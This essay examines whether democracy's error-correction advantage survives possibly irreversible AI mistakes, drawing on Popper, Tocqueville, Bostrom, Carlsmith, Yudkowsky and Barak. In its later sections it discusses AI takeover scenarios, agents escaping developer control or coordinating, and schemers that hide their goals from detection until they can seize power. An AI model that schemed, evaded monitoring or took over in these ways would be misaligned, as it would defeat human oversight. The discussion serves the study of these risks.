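# Irreversible Mistakes and the Error-Correction Case for Democratic Control of AI

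## The error-correction argument for democracy and what it assumes

The error-correction argument holds that a democracy detects and undoes its mistakes, including bad rulers, better than other regimes do. This is a modest defence of democracy, since those who make it concede that voters elect incompetent leaders and that elected governments pass laws that backfire. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his work on scientific method, gave the argument its most famous form. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, had published a version of it about a century earlier.

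The error-correction argument assumes that a society survives its mistakes and can still act on what it has learned. For taxes, housing policy and most diplomatic blunders, this assumption is so safe that few people state it. Some researchers think that powerful artificial intelligence could make it false. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and about small groups that might use AI to make their own rule permanent. If one mistake could end a society's power to correct mistakes, the value of that power depends on how correction works in ordinary cases and what it requires.

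### Popper's question about bad rulers

Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand, as his contribution to the war against fascism. He used "open society" to mean one in which people can freely criticise policies and rulers and replace them without violence. He later complained that readers had missed the book's main point about democracy, and in old age he restated it in two short magazine articles.

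*From the archives* (Popper, 1988), an essay for The Economist, traces the question of who should rule from Plato to Marx. Plato answered that the best should, medieval Christians that God should through his representatives, and Marx that the workers should. Popper proposed replacing this with the more practical question of how to arrange a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, before those rulers cause "too much harm". A year earlier, in *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, he had used this test to sort all states into those whose people can remove the government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. He cared little what a state was called, so Britain and Denmark passed despite being monarchies, and the German Democratic Republic failed despite its name.

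Popper claimed very little for voters' judgment. Of majority decisions he wrote, "We do not even say that it will usually be right." He valued elections because they let voters dismiss a government. A government that can be dismissed has a strong incentive to keep voters content, and it loses that incentive once it knows they can't easily remove it. A large party that suffers a disastrous defeat also usually reforms itself, because otherwise it would not survive. But voters have to know whom to punish. Popper disliked proportional representation because coalition partners can blame one another, and a censured leader may stay in office with the help of a small party. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on a government that was fully responsible for its record.

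Popper's question concerns how much harm a bad ruler can do, but his answer, dismissal by majority vote, comes after the harm. In ordinary politics this delay hardly matters, because a government seldom does unbearable damage in one term. If a single decision could do that much damage, the vote would come too late to solve Popper's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he also insisted on checks and balances, which restrain a ruler before the damage, but that he gave relatively little thought to designing such institutions.

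Popper also had a moral reason for preferring democracy, separate from error correction. He thought that a dictator, even a benevolent one, robs everyone else of responsibility for their common affairs, and he denied that any majority, however large, may vote away the power to dismiss the government. Someone who accepts this moral claim will still prefer democracy even if the error-correction argument fails.

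### Small reforms and large ones

Elections remove rulers. For policies, Popper recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering. Reformers change one institution at a time, aim at a concrete evil such as unemployment or disease, compare what happens with what they expected, and adjust. His examples included health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. He took the method from science, where researchers propose a theory, test it and discard it if it fails. (Science has an advantage he liked to point out, that our theories can die in our place. In politics people live inside the experiment.)

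Popper opposed attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, which he called Utopian engineering. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) reconstructs the case against it. Rebuilding a society hurts many people for a long time, so the planners need enough power to override complaints. It takes generations, so successive powerful rulers would all have to stay loyal to the same plan. And nobody knows enough to draw up the plan. Alexander finds a flaw in the last step. Popper says we *cannot* have this knowledge, but his only reason is that we lack experience of such planning, which people might gain. Soviet planners tried extensively, and Alexander thinks their failure shows that Popper was right for a reason he hadn't given.

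Two of Alexander's Soviet examples show correction going wrong. Funeral directors had to build the number of coffins in the plan, so if the planners had forecast 1,000 deaths in a district and only 800 people died, the directors still built all 1,000 coffins. Chandeliers grew so heavy that they threatened to tear out of the ceiling, because officials judged factories by the quantity of raw materials they used. Khrushchev complained about this absurdity in 1957, but his remedy was to have the central planners set prices as well. The head of the state had noticed the error without correcting it, and the planners had cut themselves off from the local knowledge that would have helped.

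The two halves of Popper's theory support each other, because rulers who suppress criticism lose the information that small experiments are meant to yield. Democracy therefore makes piecemeal correction easier, but it does not guarantee it. A dictator could in principle run careful pilot schemes, and an elected government could risk the whole country on one reform.

It can also be hard to tell a small step from a large one at the time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his two major political books. Yet the collectivisation of Soviet agriculture led to some 10 million deaths. A company that releases one AI model after another also seems to proceed piecemeal. Whether it does depends on how much of society each release changes, and the company may find that out only afterwards.

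### Tocqueville's condition

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville argued that aristocrats make better laws because they resist passing moods, plan over long periods, and can make many laws work together towards one end. Democratic laws, he thought, tend to be defective or badly timed. Democracies could prosper anyway, partly because the majority may be mistaken but has no interest in harming itself, and partly because they can repair their mistakes, an advantage he thought the Americans enjoyed to an unusual degree. The Mansfield translation, which the essay *Repairable Mistakes* quotes, calls this the Americans' "great privilege" of being able "to have repairable mistakes".

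Tocqueville's praise comes with a condition that people who quote it often leave out. He recommends democracy, despite its flaws, only for a community that can bear bad laws for a while and can "await, without destruction, the general tendency of the legislation". He believed the United States was such a community.

Tocqueville had seen how slowly a democracy could correct its mistakes. Someone in Philadelphia told him that cheap spirits caused nearly all the crime in America. When he asked why legislators didn't tax them, he was told that they had often considered it but feared a revolt, and that anyone who voted for the tax would lose his seat. American statesmen advised patience, saying that people who felt the harm would learn what they needed. Tocqueville thought this was often true, but he also thought that a democracy learns the truth only from experience, and that many peoples would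 perish while they waited for the results of their errors. He was thinking mainly of war. Over a century, he supposed, a democratic republic would grow richer and more populous than the despotic states around it, but it would have risked conquest by them several times. The young United States had time to learn slowly because it had no powerful neighbours on its own continent.

A people can also fail Tocqueville's condition without perishing. *Repairable Mistakes* distinguishes a bad law that a later legislature can repeal from a law that damages the means of repair by weakening rights, concentrating authority or punishing dissent. Tocqueville feared that a democratic majority could do the same damage without a censor, by making life so hard for dissenters that they fall silent. Officials would then hear their own opinions repeated back to them. He credited local government, lawyers and juries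 with limiting this danger.

### Five steps and what each one needs

Bryan Magee, who wrote a well-known introduction to Popper, said Popper wanted a society that is good at solving problems, where people propose bold solutions, others criticise them, and the criticism can lead to real change. Gladish takes the title and theme of *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* from that passage. Adding Popper's account of elections turns this process into a loop of five steps. The table pairs each step with the condition it depends on, using an invented example in which a government charges each of a country's 200,000 shops a flat 2,000 a year.

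| Step | What it needs | The tax on shops |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Survivors: people must outlive the policy | The government expects to raise 400 million a year and to close almost no shops |
| Observe harm | Harm that people can see | Within two years 20,000 shops close, and revenue drops to 360 million |
| Trace the harm to a policy or ruler | A cause that people can identify | Closures cluster among shops with low takings, for which a flat charge is heaviest |
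| Replace the policy or the ruler | Working institutions | The opposition promises repeal, wins the election, takes office and keeps its promise |
| Try again | Enough time | The new government taxes profits instead and watches the number of closures |

Popper counted new taxes among the small experiments that governments run all the time, and this one is a good experiment by his standards because the government said beforehand what it expected. It forecast almost no closures, and even its supporters would find it hard to explain away twenty thousand.

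Repeal does not undo the harm, though. Some of the shopkeepers have gone bankrupt, others have found different work, and most of those 20,000 shops will never reopen. But the country has kept the ability to do better next time. So a mistake can do permanent damage and still be correctable in the sense the argument requires. An irreversible mistake is worse, because afterward no one is left to correct it or no one is able to.

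Each condition can fail while the others hold. A poison that takes thirty years to cause illness goes unnoticed for most of that time. A harm with many contributing causes is hard to trace. A president who cancels elections leaves people alive and aware of what went wrong but unable to act on it. And if a policy's effects spread faster than a parliament can meet, even healthy institutions may respond too late.

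The value of error correction depends on how likely each round is to be the last. Suppose a society gains an amount *v* from correcting its errors in each round it survives, and each round carries a fixed chance *p* of an irreversible mistake. The expected number of rounds it survives is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so its expected total gain is *v*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This is 99*v* when *p* is 1 per cent and 49*v* when *p* is 2 per cent. A society that gained 2*v* per round at a 2 per cent risk would therefore have an expected total of 98*v*, slightly less than the 99*v* of a neighbour that gained *v* per round at a 1 per cent risk.

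So the power to correct mistakes keeps some value even when one mistake could end it. But that value depends on how long the society lasts, and skill at repairing ordinary errors does not by itself make the society last longer. The model leaves out the possibility that people who are good at learning from small errors might also learn to lower *p*. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the strength of the error-correction argument depends heavily on the answer.

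### Can voters trace a harm to its cause?

Critics of democracy doubt that the loop works well even for taxes. A shopkeeper who has lost her business may blame the new charge when in fact a bypass took away her passing trade, or she may blame the wrong party or nobody at all. If voters know too little to connect harms with policies, they vote governments out more or less at random, and no one learns much from the results.

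The complaint goes back at least to Plato, who as a young man saw his fellow Athenians follow demagogues into unwise campaigns that ended in defeat by Sparta, and then vote to execute Socrates. Modern constitutions add other difficulties. Popper admired the American two-party system because it made blame easy to assign, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress at once, so American voters often cannot tell whose policy failed.

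A Popperian has a fairly good reply, which is that the theory doesn't require a wise or well-informed public. Voters have to decide whether to keep the people in charge, not design the tax system or diagnose its faults. Popper quotes Pericles as saying that only a few may originate a policy but everyone can judge it, then admits that we often misjudge. Still, he thinks people who have lived through a government's time in office and felt its effects have "at least some qualifications for judgment". An opposition party that wants power also has a strong incentive to trace those effects to their causes for voters and explain what the government should have done instead.

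This reply defends democracy more successfully as a way to remove rulers than as a way to improve policy. Voters who dismiss a government for a bad reason have still shown that they can dismiss it, which keeps the next one attentive. But the defeated party may draw the wrong lesson, and the winners may repeal a tax that was doing no harm. The reply also depends on experience, because Popper's voters are competent only in virtue of having felt the repercussions, and nobody has felt the repercussions of a disaster that has not happened yet. Ordinary citizens have no special qualification to judge that kind of danger and must rely on experts and rival politicians like everyone else.

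### Problems that nobody can solve one at a time

Alexander accepts much of Popper's case against rebuilding society whole, but he thinks Popper offered a false choice between fixing one institution and remaking everything. He sees a third option, which is to deal with a set of problems together because solving one affects the others. He calls this multifaceted social engineering, and his examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders changed many things at once without a blueprint for the whole of society.

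He explains why this might be necessary with a picture from evolutionary biology. Each combination of policies is a point on a map, and the height of the ground shows how well a society would do under it. Piecemeal reformers always walk uphill, so they will reach the top of some hill, but it may be a low one. Every small step from there leads down. To reach a higher peak, a society has to cross a valley and accept that things will get worse for a time.

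This seems right as a point about policy, and it seriously weakens the error-correction loop. Reformers who change ten things together will struggle to tell which one caused a harm. The valley is a worse problem, because once a government has announced that life will get worse before it gets better, worsening conditions no longer show that the plan has failed. A foolish government can then give the same excuse as a far-sighted one. Popper thought that Utopian planners were too ready to excuse present misery by pointing to a happy future.

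The case for letting voters remove governments survives Alexander's objection. He stresses that both the New Deal and Attlee's reforms had enthusiastic public support, and voters could have removed either government without working out which measure was at fault. He assumes, however, that a society can recover from any mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, large changes with unknown effects are much more dangerous than small ones, and even small changes are safe only when a society is not already close to an irreversible mistake.

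### The argument applied to AI

Applied to AI, the argument is roughly as follows. It is reconstructed from several people's claims, and none of the writers named here is responsible for all of it.

Premise 1: The people who build and govern powerful AI will make serious mistakes that they cannot foresee.

The second premise is that a society copes best with unforeseen mistakes if its members can observe the harm, trace it to a policy or a person, and replace either.

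Premise 3: Democracies do this better than regimes whose rulers nobody can vote out.

Premise 4: In a democracy, voters and the governments they elect can change what AI developers do.

Premise 5: After a mistake with AI, the society will still exist, with working institutions and enough time to try again.

Conclusion: It is better for democracies than for other regimes to control the development of powerful AI.

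Popper defended the general claims behind the first three premises, though never with AI in mind. Premise 1 applies his view that no one can foresee all the consequences of sweeping change, and premises 2 and 3 are the core of his political theory. Tocqueville supports a weaker form of premise 3, since he thought democracies were slow to learn and decidedly inferior to other governments in foreign affairs. The best-known advocate of a similar conclusion is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued that democracies must stay ahead of dictatorships in AI.

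Popper offers little support for premise 4. Voters can dismiss ministers at an election, but they can reach a company's directors only through laws, regulators and courts. Popper conceded that even civil servants, who work for the state, are "difficult, if not impossible, to make accountable". A country can hold free elections and still have very little control over the AI its companies build.

Premise 5 is Tocqueville's condition applied to AI instead of bad laws. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, have both argued that some AI failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. If they are right about even a few possible failures, the conclusion would not follow for those cases even if the first four premises were true. A defender of democracy could instead claim that open criticism also prevents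 irreversible mistakes. That may be true, but it is a claim that democracies make fewer errors of a particular kind, and Popper's theory was meant to avoid relying on claims that democracies err less.

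## Which AI mistakes could not be undone

People can correct most AI mistakes. If a chatbot gives thousands of taxpayers bad advice, they can complain, sue, switch to a competitor or vote for stricter rules. The fifth premise of the argument for democratic control is that society will survive a mistake with working institutions and time to try again. It fails only if some AI mistakes are bad enough to prevent that.

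*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the standard definition of the worst mistakes. It classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is endurable if its victims can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either destroy all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

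This is a very high standard. Bostrom excluded both a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either, even if some of the victims could not. A mistake that leads to genocide can therefore be irreversible for the people it destroys even if humanity recovers.

Bostrom's next claim conflicts directly with the error-correction argument. People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these hazards recurred. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Societies would have to foresee such dangers and pay in advance to prevent them, and they could not rely on institutions that had developed to handle ordinary hazards.

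This claim is too strong if taken literally, and Bostrom qualified it in a footnote. People can sometimes learn from milder versions of a catastrophe, even though they could not learn from the final event itself. Small meteors, for example, help researchers estimate the chance of one large enough to wipe out a species. He thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether people can learn enough about the final failure from small ones.

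### Where the correction loop breaks

Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that have little in common apart from being final. Which step of the loop fails matters for the error-correction argument because it determines what a society would have to protect beforehand. People often call the last mistake in the table irreversible, but it may not be.

| Mistake | Step that fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
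| Human extinction | All of them, since nobody survives the act | Nothing |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Replacing the policy or the ruler | Survivors, who may know exactly what went wrong |
| Slow loss of human influence | At first, observing the harm and tracing it; later, replacing the policy | Institutions that respond less and less to people |
| Public release of a dangerous model's weights | Withdrawing the model | Survivors, institutions and often enough time to limit the harm |

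In Bostrom's example of extinction, people build a superintelligence, an AI system with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans, and give it badly chosen goals. When one of them asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

A takeover could stop short of that and leave survivors who, like citizens whose president has cancelled elections, knew what had gone wrong but could not act on it. (A small group of people who used AI to make their own rule permanent would leave everyone else in the same position.)

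In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose that power without any coup. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need shrinks, and deliberate controls such as voting may weaken with it. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, since whoever has economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever rebelled.

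A tax office might replace its clerks with AI, a newspaper most of its reporters, and a political party its policy staff. Each decision would save money and do little visible harm. Voters who disliked the overall result would have no single policy to repeal, and a government that reversed course alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People could hold a shrinking share of a growing economy and still be better off, so a relative loss that will eventually become absolute may look like prosperity for years.

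This is in some ways a harder case for Popper than a sudden takeover, because it erodes the incentive his theory relies on, a government's need to keep voters content. But the argument describes a pressure and does not prove that people would fail to resist it. Citizens could tax the wealth that AI produces and reserve certain decisions for humans, though they would have to do so while their votes still influenced the government.

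A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights to itself can switch its model off, but once it publishes them, people make copies and it cannot recall them all. Bostrom saw a similar problem in biology. Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open scientific literature, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such dangerous information.

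Still, whether a permanent release is an irreversible mistake depends on how well people can manage the consequences. If the model writes crude malware, software companies can patch the weaknesses it exploits, but if it helps amateurs make a contagious virus, millions of people might die before a vaccine arrives.

### The cost and time of repair

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives a clear example of an error that destroyed the means of correcting errors. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates and NASA permanently lost contact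 with it.

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree, which one can measure by the resources and time a repair would take. A commenter on *Irretrievability* restated the problem in terms of control theory, saying that control fails when a system goes off course faster than its controller can bring it back. On this account, the French lost to Germany in 1940 because they underestimated how fast the Germans would advance and overestimated how fast their own troops would respond.

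A mistake could also become irreversible without society noticing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that taking back the decisions a country has handed to AI would cost 2 per cent of national income today, and that this cost doubles every five years as people lose the skills they would need. Suppose too that voters and their representatives can redirect 40 per cent of national income today, and that this share halves every ten years. After ten years, the repair would cost 8 per cent and they could redirect 20 per cent. After fifteen years, it would cost 16 per cent and they could redirect about 14 per cent. The mistake would have become irreversible between the tenth and fifteenth years, perhaps without any major event to mark the change.

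### What makes a try critical

People who fear an AI takeover often say that humanity must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time safety depends on an assumption and nobody could recover if it proved false. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, analysed this phrase, and several of his points make it less frightening.

He says that any act is a critical try relative to some assumption. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting her life that it isn't poisoned, and if she is wrong, she won't learn from the mistake. She drinks anyway because the chance is tiny. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano might conceivably set off an eruption that ended humanity, but the experiment may be perfectly reasonable if the evidence makes this extremely unlikely. A failure isn't more likely just because it would be final. The first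 try also isn't special merely because it comes first, since anyone who wants never to fail has to succeed on the second and third tries too.

People also do some very hard things successfully the first time, such as the Moon landing, which is Carlsmith's example. Engineers do this by practising where the stakes are lower and conditions are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Carlsmith thinks AI developers can also learn from failures that don't end the world. For instance, they might catch a system attempting a takeover and study how it happened. He concludes that the serious worry is the narrower one that safe rehearsals with AI will not resemble the dangerous case closely enough.

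A gamble can be safe even when nobody has enough evidence yet to know that it is. Developers may suspect an AI system of scheming, which means pretending to share their goals in order to gain power later. Preventing scheming might take great skill, or the training process might never produce schemers, in which case every way of proceeding would turn out fine. Bostrom made a related point about the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because people have to decide on the evidence they have at the time.

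### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could disempower everyone else if it tried. Until then AI systems are too weak to do this, but afterwards people are safe only if the systems don't choose to take over. He distinguishes four forms this advantage might take, based on how many systems would have to act and whether they would have to act together.

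With a *unilateral* advantage, a single AI agent could take over without help from any other. (An agent here is an AI system that pursues goals, and copies working towards the same ends count as one agent.) Carlsmith thinks humanity can avoid this, and should try to, by spreading power widely and improving defences so that the rest of the world is too strong for any one agent to defeat. That would be difficult if an agent could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of everyone else.

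A *coordination* advantage exists when a group of agents is able to work together and could take over by doing so. Carlsmith expects this to be harder to avoid, partly because people may use other AIs to guard against a lone agent. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may require superintelligent cybersecurity, and a country facing an army that uses AI may want AI in its own. If only agents B, C and D can restrain agent A, all four together may be more powerful than anyone left to oppose them. They may still be unable to work together if they can't communicate privately. People could also rely less on agents by using simpler AI tools and software whose behaviour they can verify. Even so, Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unchecked, some group of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually.

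With a *short-term correlation* advantage, humanity would lose control if many agents sought power within a short period, even without having agreed to. Cutting off communication would not help, because the agents might all be responding to the same event. A war or natural disaster could make power grabs more likely to succeed everywhere at once, or one agent's open rebellion could prompt others to join in before humans restored order. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, though it leads to disaster only if enough agents act at about the same time.

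With a *long-term correlation* advantage, uncoordinated attempts spread over a much longer period would be enough. That would be more dangerous, because the agents would not need to act at around the same time, but it is also easier to avoid. Suppose agent A escapes its developer's control in one country and agent B later does the same in another. If B escapes within days, the authorities may still be struggling with A, but after six months they may have regained full control.

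In those six months, journalists in an open society could report the first escape, legislators could question the company, and other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. If an agent could win alone within a few days, the society would have only the precautions it had already taken.

Carlsmith warns that nobody may know when the first critical try is happening. Each model in a series might have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last, with no obvious point at which the danger begins. Getting one model right would not be enough, because a more powerful one might follow. If a developer argues in a safety case that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer is also making a critical try with respect to that claim.

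### One try or many?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the decisive attempt at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, will differ in kind from all earlier attempts. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, argues that researchers have to align an AI system before it can kill them, using methods that must still work once it can. No safe experiment can reproduce those later conditions, because an experiment is safe only if the system has no real chance of overpowering people.

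They compare this to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob would make a trustworthy dictator. One could make him mock dictator of his town and watch how he behaved. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI system into believing it had a real opportunity to take over, but the systems they need to know about would be too capable to fall for the trick.

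Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects the sharp division between before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that AI has improved continuously, so developers will have more than one chance. His version of the story has many Bobs. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and another might become the real mayor of a town and then govern a province. For disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects to see failures grow in size, so if the worst happens, people will have had "many shots and missed them all".

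Several other researchers had grown more hopeful by early 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because he thought existing strategies would be enough. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage, because models improve rather slowly during training and are very expensive to build. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

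Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress does not remove the problem. However smoothly AI improves, there comes a point after which a failure "kills the observer" instead of leaving people able to study it, and what they learned before that point has to work after it. *Irretrievability* expands on this with another spacecraft. Mars Observer cost NASA $813 million and flew for eleven months before engineers lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked and built up in the feed lines during the flight. NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it still got only one try, even though the flight was perfectly continuous.

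He makes the same point about France's Maginot Line, the border fortifications it built after the First World War. French soldiers would have many chances to fight German soldiers, but France had only one chance to stop the invasion. Many small attempts can therefore be part of a single large one.

Yudkowsky is right that a process can be gradual without offering a second chance, so pointing to smooth progress alone doesn't answer him. But his examples don't establish that rehearsals for AI will teach too little. Barak complains that the book dwells on accidents with reactors and space probes and never mentions the many reactors and probes that worked. The discussion of *Irretrievability* produced a better way to state the disagreement. Both sides agree that people can learn something before the critical try, but they disagree about whether people can learn *enough*. Paul Christiano, an alignment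 researcher whom the commenters quote, had accused Yudkowsky of often blurring this distinction, while Yudkowsky's defenders say that his critics blur it. One commenter suggested that a try counts as a first try to the extent that it differs from all the previous tries combined.

The number of useful tries depends on when AI systems learn to hide their scheming. One commenter on Barak's essay imagines that schemers can reliably escape detection above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Developers might release a dozen models in between and learn little, because a schemer would look like an honest system. The scenario is most plausible if the schemers are allied, so that one is willing to wait for a later one to take over. Barak doubts that a system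 would develop such patience, and he thinks that with many copies and several companies involved, some schemers would get caught.

Even a fairly easy problem could be fatal if the last step were slightly new. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam machines pumped water and stayed in place, so nobody had needed to think about brakes. Cugnot left them out and allegedly drove into a wall. Later inventors could not have corrected the omission if the first crash had killed everyone. A commenter objects that developers will train many smaller models of a similar design before they train a superintelligence, so they are not making a leap like the one from pumps to vehicles. This objection is fair if the design does stay similar.

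### What evidence would change their minds

Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a view that no evidence could change. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this accusation in their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barak suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares would dismiss any success with current AI because it came before the threshold, and he asked what results would change their expectations.

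One reader who shares their worries said developers could meet this standard today: models should almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, such as not lying in their written reasoning or not deleting a user's entire codebase. He said that a full understanding of how GPT-2 Small works, a tiny and long-obsolete language model, would also shift his expectations a good deal, though probably not his overall view. Another commenter said he would expect several chances to learn if AI systems repeatedly schemed against their developers, took over a data centre and got caught before any system could win outright. He does not expect this, because he thinks progress will be continuous but very fast.

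Barak's view also implies that if alignment is going badly, the harm AI does should climb steeply for some time before anything threatens everyone. A run of worsening accidents would fit his view, though it would not be reassuring. A catastrophe without smaller failures leading up to it would count heavily against his view, as would the discovery that several generations of models had passed every check while hiding the same goal. Barak concedes that current lessons might not transfer if superintelligence came from a completely different approach.

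Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, once put a 5 to 10 per cent chance on catastrophic misalignment arising from training on huge quantities of text alone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) lowered this estimate to 1 to 5 per cent because larger models had not shown the problem. He remained more worried about training that rewards AI systems for achieving goals in the world over long periods, which could teach them to seek resources and power. In November 2025 he thought companies had not yet done enough of this training to test the danger.

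Hubinger accepts that people have learned a great deal by trial and error, but he sees a limit. In late 2025 reviewers could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was harmful. Once models do things too complex for people to check, developers will have to "one-shot" alignment by choosing a training method they trust without being able to confirm that it worked. He wants them to practice on model organisms, which are AI systems deliberately trained to misbehave in measurable ways. Leike is confident in gradual improvement, but he told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet.

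So at least some people inside the companies expect a long period of trial and error, followed by a stage at which it no longer works as it did. How much democratic correction can contribute depends on how long the first stage lasts and how people use it. If Barak is right, there will be visible failures to act on, though he admits that people might explain them away. Yudkowsky and Soares think the warnings could be much fainter. They point out that Newton's mechanics passed an enormous number of tests but would have given the wrong results for anyone sending cargo at close to the speed of light. One of the few hints of trouble was a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. They doubt that a realistic regulator would have known to refuse permission for the launch, given so much success and so small an anomaly.

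## Finding errors before they do harm

A defender of Popper can accept that some mistakes are irreversible without giving up the error-correction argument. The fifth premise, that society will survive its mistakes with AI, is essential only if people have to make a mistake in order to discover it. Often they can discover it earlier, as when an engineer finds a wrong figure in the drawings for a bridge and corrects it before the bridge is built. If critics can do the same for AI, free criticism is valuable even against mistakes that nobody could repair afterwards.

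### People and amoebas

Popper's theory of knowledge supplied the basis for this reply. His *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* treats all living things as problem-solvers that work by trial and error. An organism's body and habits amount to guesses about its surroundings. An amoeba cannot separate itself from its guess, so if the guess is wrong, "the amoeba will perish with its theory, its belief, and its habits". But people can put a theory into words, argue about it and throw it away.

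Karl Popper called the realm of theories, problems and arguments the "third world", to distinguish it from physical objects and from states of mind. To show how much depends on it, he imagined that all machines had vanished, along with everyone's knowledge of how to use them. People might rebuild civilisation after much suffering if the libraries survived, but it would take many millennia if the libraries had vanished too. An essay in The New York Review of Books connects this idea to his politics, in which citizens of an open society can drop a failed policy much as scientists drop a failed hypothesis.

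Popper claimed only that "if we are lucky" we may survive some of our mistaken theories, and he thought most of our theories were mistaken. He thought that before testing a theory, people could judge only how much it would explain and how severely they could test it. They had to test it to judge how close it came to the truth. This is a problem when the theory is that a certain bomb will not destroy the world. The obvious test is to set off the bomb, but if the theory is false, nobody will be left to learn from its failure. People can safely test only the assumptions behind the theory, one at a time.

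The New York Review essay raises a deeper difficulty. Popper denied that passing a test gives us any positive reason to believe a theory, because he rejected induction, which means drawing general conclusions from past cases. On his strict view, a safety theory that has survived a hundred tests is as conjectural as it was before the first. He could still say that people should prefer theories that have withstood criticism. But someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous machine needs to know how likely it is to be safe, and for that she has to use induction. Most people will happily do so. The argument for criticising plans in advance still holds, but it then depends on a kind of reasoning that Popper rejected.

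People cannot continually criticise all their ideas, as Graham (1996) acknowledges in an online discussion of Popper's ideas. Instead, we accept most of our theories for the time being and return to them when something goes wrong. This is sensible in ordinary life, but it leaves people exposed to a fatal assumption that has not yet caused trouble.

### What each kind of warning needs

Suppose a ferry company wants to add a car deck to one of its ships. A naval architect can calculate whether the ship would still right itself in a heavy sea. The calculation endangers nobody, but it works only if she uses the right theory, includes everything that matters and calculates correctly, or if someone else finds her mistake and the company listens.

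The company can also test a scale model in a tank. This may reveal a danger that nobody thought to calculate, provided the model behaves like the ship and the waves in the tank are like those at sea.

The company can instead build the deck and find out at sea whether the ship is still stable. The ship might lean alarmingly in a gale and then right itself. After a near miss like this, it would be hard to dispute that the deck is unsafe, but this way of finding the error depends on luck, because the first gale could just as easily sink the ship. The crew also have to report what happened, and the company has to be willing to remove a deck it has paid for.

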